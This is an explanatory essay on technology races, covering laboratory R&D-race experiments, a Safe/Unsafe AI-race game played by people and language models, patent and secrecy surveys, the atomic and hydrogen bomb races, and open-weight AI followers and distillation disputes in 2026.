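Zizzo (2002) had people play the multi-stage race of Harris and Vickers, in which, in theory, leaders invest more than followers. Level players invested more near the finish, as the model predicts, but players tended to invest more as they progressed whether they were ahead, level or behind, so this may not have been a response to the rival. Leaders invested more than followers only when the follower was far behind. The race also didn't become a near-monopoly as the gap widened, so followers gave up less readily than the model predicts.

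*Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the parameters determine whether rivals keep competing or one takes a permanent lead and total research falls. Players in the experiment were much less sensitive to these changes, and in most treatments one player became an entrenched leader.

Players in these races invested most when they were close together. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), Breitmoser and colleagues attribute this mostly to imperfect decision-making rather than rivalry. In their model, people usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when a mistake lowers their payoff only slightly.

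*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* describes a more recent experiment that varied who started ahead and how far both players were from the target. Players who were level tried hardest, leaders tried less hard, and followers tried least. Starting ahead raised a player's chance of winning.

Players in this experiment invested more after a round in which knowledge had spilled over. That fits the two-stage example, in which an unexpected theft brought the rivals level and sped up the rest of the race. But comparing one round with the next can't show whether players would have invested more in a race with no spillovers, which is what matters for moats.

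These results support the claim that people race hardest when they are level. They provide less clear evidence on whether a leader works harder than a follower.

### Safe and Unsafe

Research effort in these experiments endangered nobody. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, instead made players choose between care and speed. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies, and 340 of them finished. Each player ran a company that was racing one anonymous rival, under these rules:

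- In every round, both players choose Safe, which moves their company 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves it 1.5 steps.
- Each round also pays a few points. Two Safe players get 1 each and two Unsafe players get 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. After that, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average is nine.
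- Whoever is ahead at the end gets 100 points. If they are level, they get 50 each.
- A company that wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The chance is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. After every round, players could see their rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk.

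The rules imply the following average earnings, in points, for one player in a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe round against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two reckless companies do slightly better than two careful ones. At 60 and 90 percent, two reckless companies do much worse, but a company still needs only one extra half-step to take the whole prize from a careful rival.

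Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected a player's choice among six gambles before the race to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. But from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both treatments, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

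The small difference in what players risked may explain the first result. A winner who chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time faced a setback risk of about 34 percent in one treatment and 50 percent in the other. The prize was worth £2, so the higher risk cost that winner about 30 pence on average.

The researchers added the 10 percent treatment later, and players in it chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. In a simple comparison, this was significantly higher than in the other two treatments. But 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent treatment were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for players' backgrounds and attitudes to risk.

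#### What the rival did last

After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. They chose these exploratory analyses after seeing some of the results, and the associations they found may not be causal.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. In a model that also included the player's own earlier choices and the gap between the companies, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

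Part of this may reflect differences between pairs, since some pairs chose Unsafe more than others throughout. The researchers had registered a type of model that gives each pair its own baseline. Under that model, a player who had just chosen Safe had 1.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had chosen Unsafe, down from 1.8 times, and the effect is no longer clearly different from no effect.

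The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, being further ahead made a player less likely to choose Unsafe. The table shows the corresponding estimates for the other cases, calculated from the same model.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step ahead |
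|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

The player who was behind took more risks after choosing Safe, while the player who was ahead took more after choosing Unsafe. The difference after a Safe choice is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance when the model leaves out the player's first-round choice. A simpler model that combines the four cases shows no clear effect of position.

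Losing is also unusually safe in this game, because a company that loses the race can't suffer a setback. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always chooses Unsafe. In a nine-round race, a player who also chooses Unsafe in every round ties and earns about 7 points on average. A player who chooses Safe once and then Unsafe loses the race but keeps 16.6 points for certain. If the danger were shared, the loser would not have this protection.

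The players saw everything their rivals had done and still chose Unsafe more than half the time. People who favour verification hope that rivals who can see each other will act more cautiously, but the experiment can't show whether visibility helped because it had no treatment that hid rivals' choices. If players copy what they see, visibility could preserve restraint between two careful companies, but it could also spread recklessness from one company to the other.

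### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the Safe and Unsafe race with language models, the AI behind chatbots, instead of people. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each played against copies of themselves, producing 60 player records per model. The table compares the models with 340 people. Its last column shows which fact about the race best predicted a player's next choice.

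| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the companies |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% | Maximum risk, for two of the three |

GPT-5.4-nano and people had almost the same average but made different choices. People showed nearly all the patterns of choices in the data, while most models showed only a few.

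Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest. Two players who wanted the best joint result would do the same, and two copies of one model can coordinate on this more easily than two strangers can. The pattern also resembles a simulation by Fernández Domingos and Han in which successful strategies spread through a population. In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of it, 99 percent of choices are Unsafe at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. People's choices changed much less with risk, and to match them Fernández Domingos and Han had to make the spread of strategies depend far less on success and add more random behaviour.

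The models' choices may not show much understanding of the race. Pham and colleagues tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a round changed the companies' positions only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly 17 percent of the time. When they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, its behaviour depended on which letter stood for which word. They didn't test the seven models in the table this way.

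For each model that Pham and colleagues tested this way, changing the instructions to describe the company's executive in the boldest terms instead of the most cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points. By contrast, people's own taste for gambles was almost unrelated to their choices in the race.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time with three, four and five companies, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies, but adding companies also changed the payoffs in each round, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more rivals.

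When given no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. With the boldest descriptions, leaders took more risks than those at the back. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because companies that often choose Unsafe tend to end up in front. The same problem affects the human data, in which winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

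### The runner-up's prize

In the Safe and Unsafe race, the winner always gets all 100 points, whether the players are people or language models, so there is no fast follower. Giving the losing company part of the prize would be an easy way to add one.

Suppose the winner got 60 points and the loser 40, with the maximum risk at 90 percent. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, playing Unsafe once would earn about 63 points, compared with 59 for always playing Safe. The gain would be 4 points instead of 40. With a split of 55 to 45, there would be no gain. None of these experiments tested prizes this close, so it is unknown whether people would respond to the smaller gap. There is reason to doubt it, because these players did not respond when the maximum risk changed from 60 to 90 percent, although the gap between the prizes is much easier to see.

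The experiments are also limited by their small stakes. Participants can lose only the money they came to win, and a setback in the AI race experiment cost a winner a little over £2. People who take risks with that amount might be much more careful with a company or a country, or they might race harder because winning would be worth so much more. The average level of recklessness in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to real races, and comparisons between treatments are more useful.

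It's less clear how much the choice of players matters. Students have no investors to answer to and no staff who might object to a dangerous shortcut. Fernández Domingos and Han's players were not specifically students, and their average age was about 28, but they also decided alone and within two minutes. Boards and governments deliberate, and unlike these players, they can talk to their rivals.

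Players in a short race have little time to benefit from restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the threat of a long race sustains restraint, but that threat is weak for a player who expects nine rounds against a stranger. The experiment therefore probably understates how well long-standing rivals could cooperate. Aghion and colleagues' result for laggards also depends on the horizon, since a firm with little time left gains less from catching up.

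In the AI race experiment, a virtual die decides when the race ends, whatever the players do. Unsafe choices can change who wins but can't bring the technology any sooner, which limits what the experiment can show about arrival dates.

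## What past technology races show

Players in laboratory experiments raced for a few pounds, and nothing they did could end the race sooner. Companies and governments have raced for much more, and how they raced sometimes moved a technology's arrival by years. They left records of research budgets, patents, market shares and test dates, but these don't show the incentive to be first, which depended on what people expected to gain at the time. Researchers also can't count the projects that firms never started because they expected rivals to copy their work.

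### The price of copying

Economists had long argued that cheap copying discourages invention, but nobody measured the cost of copying until Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner did so in 1981. They collected figures on 48 new products from American firms in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. The cost of imitation covered everything from research to building a plant and starting to sell, including getting round any patent. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. Mansfield (1984) summarises the results in *R&D and Innovation*.

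On average, an imitator spent 65 percent as much as the innovator and took 70 percent as long. But for about half of the products, the imitator spent either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much. A later account, Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reports that copying cost at least as much as inventing for about one product in seven. Often this was because the innovator had practical know-how that no patent disclosed.

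If these averages apply to the 60-month example, where developing the product costs 100, copying it costs 65. With a three-month lead, the leader makes 44 and the follower 49, so neither has much reason to wait for the other. But three months is a short lead by Mansfield's measure. If the product took three years to develop and a rival began work on the day it went on sale, the lead would be about 25 months. The leader would then make 220 and the follower 5, so each firm would have a strong incentive to be first. Real leads would often be shorter, because rivals may start before the launch.

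Patents raised the cost of copying by a median of 11 percent overall, and by about 30 percent for drugs, 10 percent for chemicals and 7 percent for electronics and machinery. By the firms' estimates for 33 products, a patent added less than 20 percent to the cost of copying 23 of them and at least doubled it for six. Rivals copied 60 percent of successful patented products within four years of launch. Firms thought patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months in about half of the cases, and by four years or more in about 15 percent.

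All 48 products had reached the market. The sample therefore leaves out any product that a firm decided not to develop because it would be cheap to copy, so copying may be easier for inventions in general than these figures suggest. Mansfield and colleagues tried to account for the missing products by asking firms which of their patented innovations they would have dropped without a patent. Firms said they would have dropped about half, most of them drugs. Excluding drugs, the share was less than a quarter.

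A second survey covered 100 firms in 12 industries. Drug and chemical firms said patents were essential for at least 30 percent of their inventions, while firms in office equipment, motor vehicles, rubber and textiles said patents were essential for none. This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring the incentive directly, but the answers are guesses about what would have happened without patents, from firms with an interest in keeping them.

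*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports a larger survey of 650 research managers across 130 lines of business, which also asked how long copying takes. The managers described their industry instead of their own company, which made it easier to answer frankly. The table counts industries by the median answer on how long it takes to match a rival's new product well enough to affect the market.

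| New product | Under 1 year | 1 to 3 years | Over 3 years | Not possible in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 8 | 64 | 48 | 9 |
| Major, unpatented | 25 | 89 | 13 | 2 |
| Typical, patented | 44 | 72 | 10 | 3 |
| Typical, unpatented | 85 | 39 | 5 | 0 |

In most industries, a follower could match an ordinary unpatented product within a year, but matching a major one took longer. Managers in the typical industry thought that only three to five firms could copy a major new product.

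Patents sometimes made copying easier. Depending on the kind of innovation, two to 14 industries reported that a patent reduced the cost or time of copying, and many of them also complained that patent documents disclosed too much. But copying guided missiles and some industrial machinery was very expensive even though patents were weak, presumably because the products were so complicated.

### Why managers preferred secrecy and speed

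In their 1983 survey, Levin and colleagues also asked how well different methods protect the advantage that a firm gains from an innovation, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed 1,478 American research laboratories in 1994 and asked what share of recent innovations each method had protected effectively.

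| Means of protection | 1983, products | 1983, processes | 1994, products | 1994, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.1 | 5.0 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
| Manufacturing capability | Not asked | Not asked | 46% | 43% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |

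In 1983, drugs were the only one of the 18 most heavily sampled industries in which most managers rated product patents above every other means of protecting an innovation. Levin and colleagues think this is because a court can easily tell whether two molecules are the same, but has more trouble deciding whether two parts of a complicated machine do the same job in the same way. In other industries, managers' main complaint about patents was that competitors could legally invent around them.

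Secrecy suits processes better than products, which rivals can buy and take apart. But secrecy became much more important for products as well between the 1983 and 1994 surveys. Cohen and colleagues compared 33 industries, using only large firms to match the earlier sample. Secrecy ranked first or second among ways to protect products in none of these industries in 1983 and in 24 of them in 1994.

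The two surveys used different scales and wording, which may explain part of the shift toward secrecy. Cohen and colleagues couldn't say what caused the shift, but they doubt that the survey differences explain most of it, partly because managers also worried more about disclosure. One chemical industry executive asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?" Secrecy produces fewer spillovers than the other means of protection, so its spread should slow followers down.

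Firms also build moats into their products. *Innovation Beyond Patents* (Henry and Ruiz-Aliseda, 2012) gives the example of chip makers that set circuits in epoxy resin, so that opening the casing destroys the electronics. Software firms scramble their code, and some companies pay researchers well enough to keep them from moving to a rival. In the paper's model of such spending, imitators may hold back in the hope that another will do the hard work first, because if the first copier doesn't protect what it has learned, the rest can copy it for free. This waiting gives the leader more time.

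Firms apply for many patents even though patents protect inventions so poorly. The 1994 survey found that 82 percent of firms that patented products did so partly to stop rivals from patenting related inventions, and 47 percent to use the patents in negotiations. In electronics, a company may need hundreds of technologies that belong to its competitors, so the large firms build up patents and trade the rights to them. This lets them use one another's inventions but excludes newcomers that have nothing to trade. Cohen and colleagues describe the result as a race to own more patents than rivals, which raises the cost of innovation and may bring little extra research. The patent record shows a race in this case, but the firms are competing for bargaining power, and the technology need not arrive any sooner.

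Managers may report that a moat works even if it doesn't make firms move faster. The best evidence from the 1983 data on whether moats speed firms up is mixed. Richard Levin, Wesley Cohen and David Mowery compared industries and found that new products and processes appeared faster where the best available protection was stronger, but protection had no clear effect on how much industries spent on research. Levin and colleagues suggest that stronger protection may discourage research aimed at copying more than it encourages research aimed at something new. A later comparison of individual business units found that protection, technical opportunity and demand together explained about half of the differences in research spending between industries, but it doesn't show how much protection alone explained.

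Managers' ratings of lead time were almost unrelated to how long copying took. A firm with a head start in production and a good sales force could apparently profit from being first even when rivals matched its product quickly, as a firm with lock-in could in the 60-month example.

### Disk drives and drugs

Economists can use the hard disk drive industry to test whether firms respond to their position in a race, because they can tell which firms are ahead. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), Josh Lerner ranked manufacturers from 1971 to 1988 by how densely their drives stored data, and found that firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader did. This fits Reinganum's 1983 model, in which the incumbent is reluctant to replace its own product, but not the models with several stages, in which the leader works hardest.

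However, new drives measure results rather than effort. A follower knows that the leader's density is achievable and can often find out roughly how the leader did it, so it may improve faster without trying harder. Lerner's result is therefore good evidence that followers keep competing, but weaker evidence that they have the stronger incentive. It also doesn't show how fast the leader would have improved without followers.

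Patents were more effective in drugs than in any other industry, so drugs should be the best place to find a race. Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson studied internal research records from ten large pharmaceutical companies for *Racing to Invest?* (1994) and found little sign that the companies raced. A company's spending on a line of research depended mainly on its own past work and on the scientific opportunities, and only weakly on its rivals' spending. A company's research tended to be more productive when its rivals made discoveries, which suggests that it benefited from spillovers.

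The likely reason is that drug research seldom has a single prize. Several companies can patent different molecules for the same illness, so the second to finish may still make money. Cockburn and Henderson tested whether companies react to one another, which is a narrower question than whether patents make them spend more. Patents could double every company's research budget without making any of them watch its rivals. Cockburn and Henderson's result is therefore compatible with what firms told Mansfield, that they would not have developed many of their drugs without patents.

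### The fate of pioneers

In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis reconstructed the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories from reports written at the time, which let them include pioneers that had disappeared and that earlier studies had often missed. They found that 47 percent of pioneers failed and that pioneers' average market share was about 10 percent, much lower than other researchers had reported. The firms that led the market in its early growth years did far better, though they entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

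If firms had known these figures, many might have been less eager to go first. But firms decide whether to race based on what they believe, and for years researchers reported that pioneers usually won. The averages also mix categories in which the pioneer had no moat with a few in which it had a strong one, and a company can reasonably race if it believes it has found one of the few. Consumer brands also differ greatly from technologies that cost billions to develop, where a slow follower may never enter.

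In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams measured how a moat affected later research. She studied genes that Celera Genomics had sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Celera charged companies for its data and barred users from passing them on until the public project published the same sequences, which took two years at most. Williams found that Celera's genes had 20 to 30 percent fewer research publications and diagnostic tests than genes that had always been public.

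To check whether Celera had simply sequenced less promising genes, Williams followed the same genes before and after they became public, and still found an effect from Celera's protection. Competition from Celera had sped up the public project, but the protection that made Celera's work worthwhile delayed some uses of the genes.

The result may not apply to patents. Bhaven Sampat and Williams later compared patented genes with genes for which the patent office had refused an application, and found no measurable effect on later research. One difference is that patents make the protected information public, while Celera's contracts restricted who could see its data. Levin and colleagues thought that strong legal protection might have made the semiconductor industry's rapid progress in the 1950s and 1960s impossible, since each firm built on the others' work. Neither case shows how hard firms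 would have tried to make the first advance if they had expected no protection.

### The atomic bomb and the American lead

The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, an Allied intelligence mission had found that the Germans were nowhere near having one, but the American work continued at full speed.

American officials disagreed about how long the United States would be the only country with the bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research, told the Secretary of War in September 1944 that any country with good scientists and resources could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need 15 to 20 years because he believed it lacked industry and good uranium ore, which the United States and Britain were buying up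 around the world. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test.

Spies helped the Soviet Union build its atomic bomb by passing on about 10,000 pages of technical material from the American project. Two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, so Soviet officials could be more confident that it was real. Stalin chose to follow the American path closely because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable. His engineers also had the Smyth Report, the official American account of the project, which the US government published within days of the attack on Hiroshima. The report left out much of the detail, and the spies filled in some of the gaps.

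David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union two to three years in building an atomic bomb. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), was less sure that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked everything they received so laboriously, but he had no doubt that it spared them a good deal of uncertainty. Holloway's estimate is an informed judgement, since nobody can know how the project would have gone without the spies. The Soviet physicists' success with a design of their own supports it. That design was lighter and more powerful than the American one, and they tested it successfully in 1951.

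Groves also planned to keep the lead by controlling uranium, but this moat depended on keeping the plutonium bomb's design secret. Soviet uranium ore was poor, and extracting enough bomb-grade uranium from it would have been slow and expensive. The ore was good enough for making plutonium, but a plutonium bomb needs a far more complicated mechanism, and Fuchs and Hall had already given the Soviets its design.

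The thefts are a poor test of whether weak security discourages a race, because American leaders didn't know how much the spies had taken. Their open disagreement about how long the lead would last is more informative. Bush and Conant expected a fast follower and still wanted the bomb, since even a short lead might end the war. But because they thought secrecy would soon fail and a secret arms race would follow, they proposed sharing scientific information afterward through an international body. Groves, who expected a long monopoly, was more willing to rely on it.

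So the prospect of a short lead made an agreement look more attractive, as the models of agreements would predict. But the theft itself made an agreement harder to reach. In 1946 the public learned that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had spied for the Soviet Union, which may have made the United States less likely to hand control of nuclear weapons to an international body.

Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, even though his spies were supplying much of what the Americans had learned. The Soviet Union still had to build the reactors and factories, so even with the designs it had years of work to do. Stalin had good reason to want the bomb early. In 1950 he agreed to support North Korea's invasion of the South, which he had earlier refused to do, and some historians think that having the bomb made him readier to take the risk. If Holloway is right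 about how much time the spying saved, the Soviet Union would not have had a bomb by the start of that war without it.

### Whether to build the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, the United States had to decide whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission not to launch an all-out effort. They objected to a weapon that could hardly be used except against whole cities, doubted that the existing design would work, and worried that the effort would take reactor capacity away from making ordinary atomic bombs.

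Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, two members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, wanted to invite other countries to join the United States in promising not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They argued that the United States could probably detect a test if anyone broke the promise, and that its atomic bombs were enough to retaliate with. President Truman decided on 31 January 1950 that the work should go ahead.

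Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, later concluded that the committee had been right. In *The Advisors* (1976), he argued from the dates of the tests that the United States could have held back safely because it could have followed quickly if the Soviet Union had gone first.

| Date | Test |
|---|---|
| November 1952 | First American hydrogen bomb, about 10 megatons, too large to use as a weapon |
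| November 1952 | American atomic bomb without fusion, about 0.5 megatons |
| August 1953 | Soviet bomb that used some fusion, about 0.4 megatons |
| March 1954 | American hydrogen bomb that aircraft could carry, about 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | First full Soviet hydrogen bomb, about 1.6 megatons |

York compared these events with two imagined histories. In the one he thought more likely, American restraint would have slowed the Soviet programme as well. In the worst case he thought plausible, the Soviet Union would have kept to the same dates, and the United States would have started in earnest after the Soviet test of August 1953. York thought the United States would still have caught up before the gap mattered. In the meantime it would have had a large stock of atomic bombs, some as powerful as the Soviet bomb of 1953.

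The first American hydrogen bomb came 33 months after Truman's decision. If the Americans had started in August 1953 and taken as long, they would have had one in roughly May 1956, six months after the first full Soviet bomb. The gap could have been smaller, because the Americans needed only about 20 months once they had the design that worked, in early 1951. It could also have been larger if nobody had been working hard enough to find that design.

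The fast follower in York's argument differs from the one in the patent models because the United States would have caught up through its own laboratories and reactors, without copying anything. Such a follower risks little by letting its rival go first, as long as it notices when the rival succeeds and the rival can't do decisive harm in the meantime. York was in effect saying that W − L, the difference in value between first and second place, was small for the United States. He didn't claim that it looked small to the people who had to decide.

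The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered it intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb while the United States did not, and doubted that American restraint would influence Stalin. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that moral arguments would not deter the Soviet government. According to accounts of the final meeting, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When told they could, he said the United States had no choice but to build it.

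Officials had also just learned not to trust their estimates of the lead. The CIA had been wrong by almost four years about the most likely date of a Soviet atomic bomb, so a promise that the United States could always catch up in time was hard to believe. Aircraft could detect the fallout from a test, but officials had no way to tell how close Soviet laboratories were to one, the problem that models of verification describe. The arrival of a follower therefore made the leader speed up in 1950. Models with close rivals predict this, but the Americans may simply have been reacting to a hostile country that now had a nuclear weapon.

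The suspicion that spying had given Moscow the secret was also enough to add to the hurry. Fuchs confessed to spying in January 1950, and his arrest became public just after Truman's decision. He had attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in 1946, so American officials had to assume that Moscow knew what had been said there. In March Truman approved a faster programme and preparations for production. The design discussed in 1946 didn't work, and historians still disagree about whether anything Fuchs passed on helped the later Soviet bomb.

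Evidence from the Soviet side appeared after York had written his book. A group under Igor Tamm had been working on the hydrogen bomb since 1948, before the American debate began. Andrei Sakharov, a member of the group, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way. This counts heavily against the history York thought more likely, in which restraint would have been mutual. It weakens his worst case less, because that case already assumes that the Soviet Union kept going. The remaining dispute about the worst case is how much danger the United States would have faced during the several months, or perhaps a year or two, when only the Soviet Union had the weapon.

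The memoranda of 1949 and 1950 are better evidence of an incentive to race than any survey or market record, because people wrote down what they feared before they knew the outcome. But those people were also trying to win an argument, and officials who wanted the bomb had a strong reason to make coming second sound as bad as possible.

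## The AI industry since 2023

Followers in AI have been fast since at least 2023. Chinese companies in particular have come close to the leading American models within months and at much lower cost. The leaders have still kept raising their spending, which suggests that fast followers do not always slow a race by making it less attractive to stay ahead.

### How far behind the followers are

The easiest followers to measure are the developers of open-weight models, who publish the weights for anyone to download and run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the two groups on an index that combines many standard tests. Since January, the best open-weight model had been about four months behind the best closed one on average, compared with three months between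 January 2023 and October 2025.

This method favors the followers. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. If the method required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag would be six months. On average, the best open-weight model scored 8 points below the best model in the world on the same day. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

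Other tests give a similar range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking skills in October 2026 and about seven months for understanding photos of half-built furniture. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the firm Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. By then the best closed model scored 60 and GLM-5.2 scored 51.

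Followers probably trail by more than these figures suggest. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. The lag also varies with the advance. On the tests in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. But the first strong open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek's R1, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. (A reasoning model works through a problem step by step before it answers.)

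The leaders' closest rivals are each other. The table shows scores from Epoch AI's May data.

| Released | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 153.7 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | Moonshot AI | 148.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 155.3 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
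| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |

Each score is uncertain by several points, so nobody can be sure which of the three American companies was ahead in February. Any lead among their released models lasted weeks at most.

### How followers keep up

Followers have much less compute than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Even so, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute used to train GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

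Spillovers partly explain how quickly followers catch up. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and companies can often reconstruct a method from public information. Knowing that something is possible also helps. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its debut.

A follower that learned a leader's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so working out their methods takes a lot of compute. Leaders also learn from followers, especially those that publish their work.

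Distillation helps followers more than leaders. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of output are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. The table shows how well smaller models did after DeepSeek trained them on R1's answers.

| Model | Size (billions of active parameters) | Maths test | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
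| R1 itself | 37 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 7 | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 kept most of its ability in mathematics but lost much of its ability in science. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a company reach nearly the same broad abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. A company that wants a strong reasoning model also has to train it by trial and error, which takes additional compute.

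### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Just Security reported that OpenAI had also told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

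In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions against companies that extract American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A day later, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on a White House memo that blamed actors based mostly in China. Writers at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the memo as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially with open models. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle.

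The strongest official claim came in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They said it significantly shortens development and cuts the cost of training a frontier model.

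Some of the agencies' dates don't match the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 and V3 first appeared. DeepSeek could have used those two models only for later versions.

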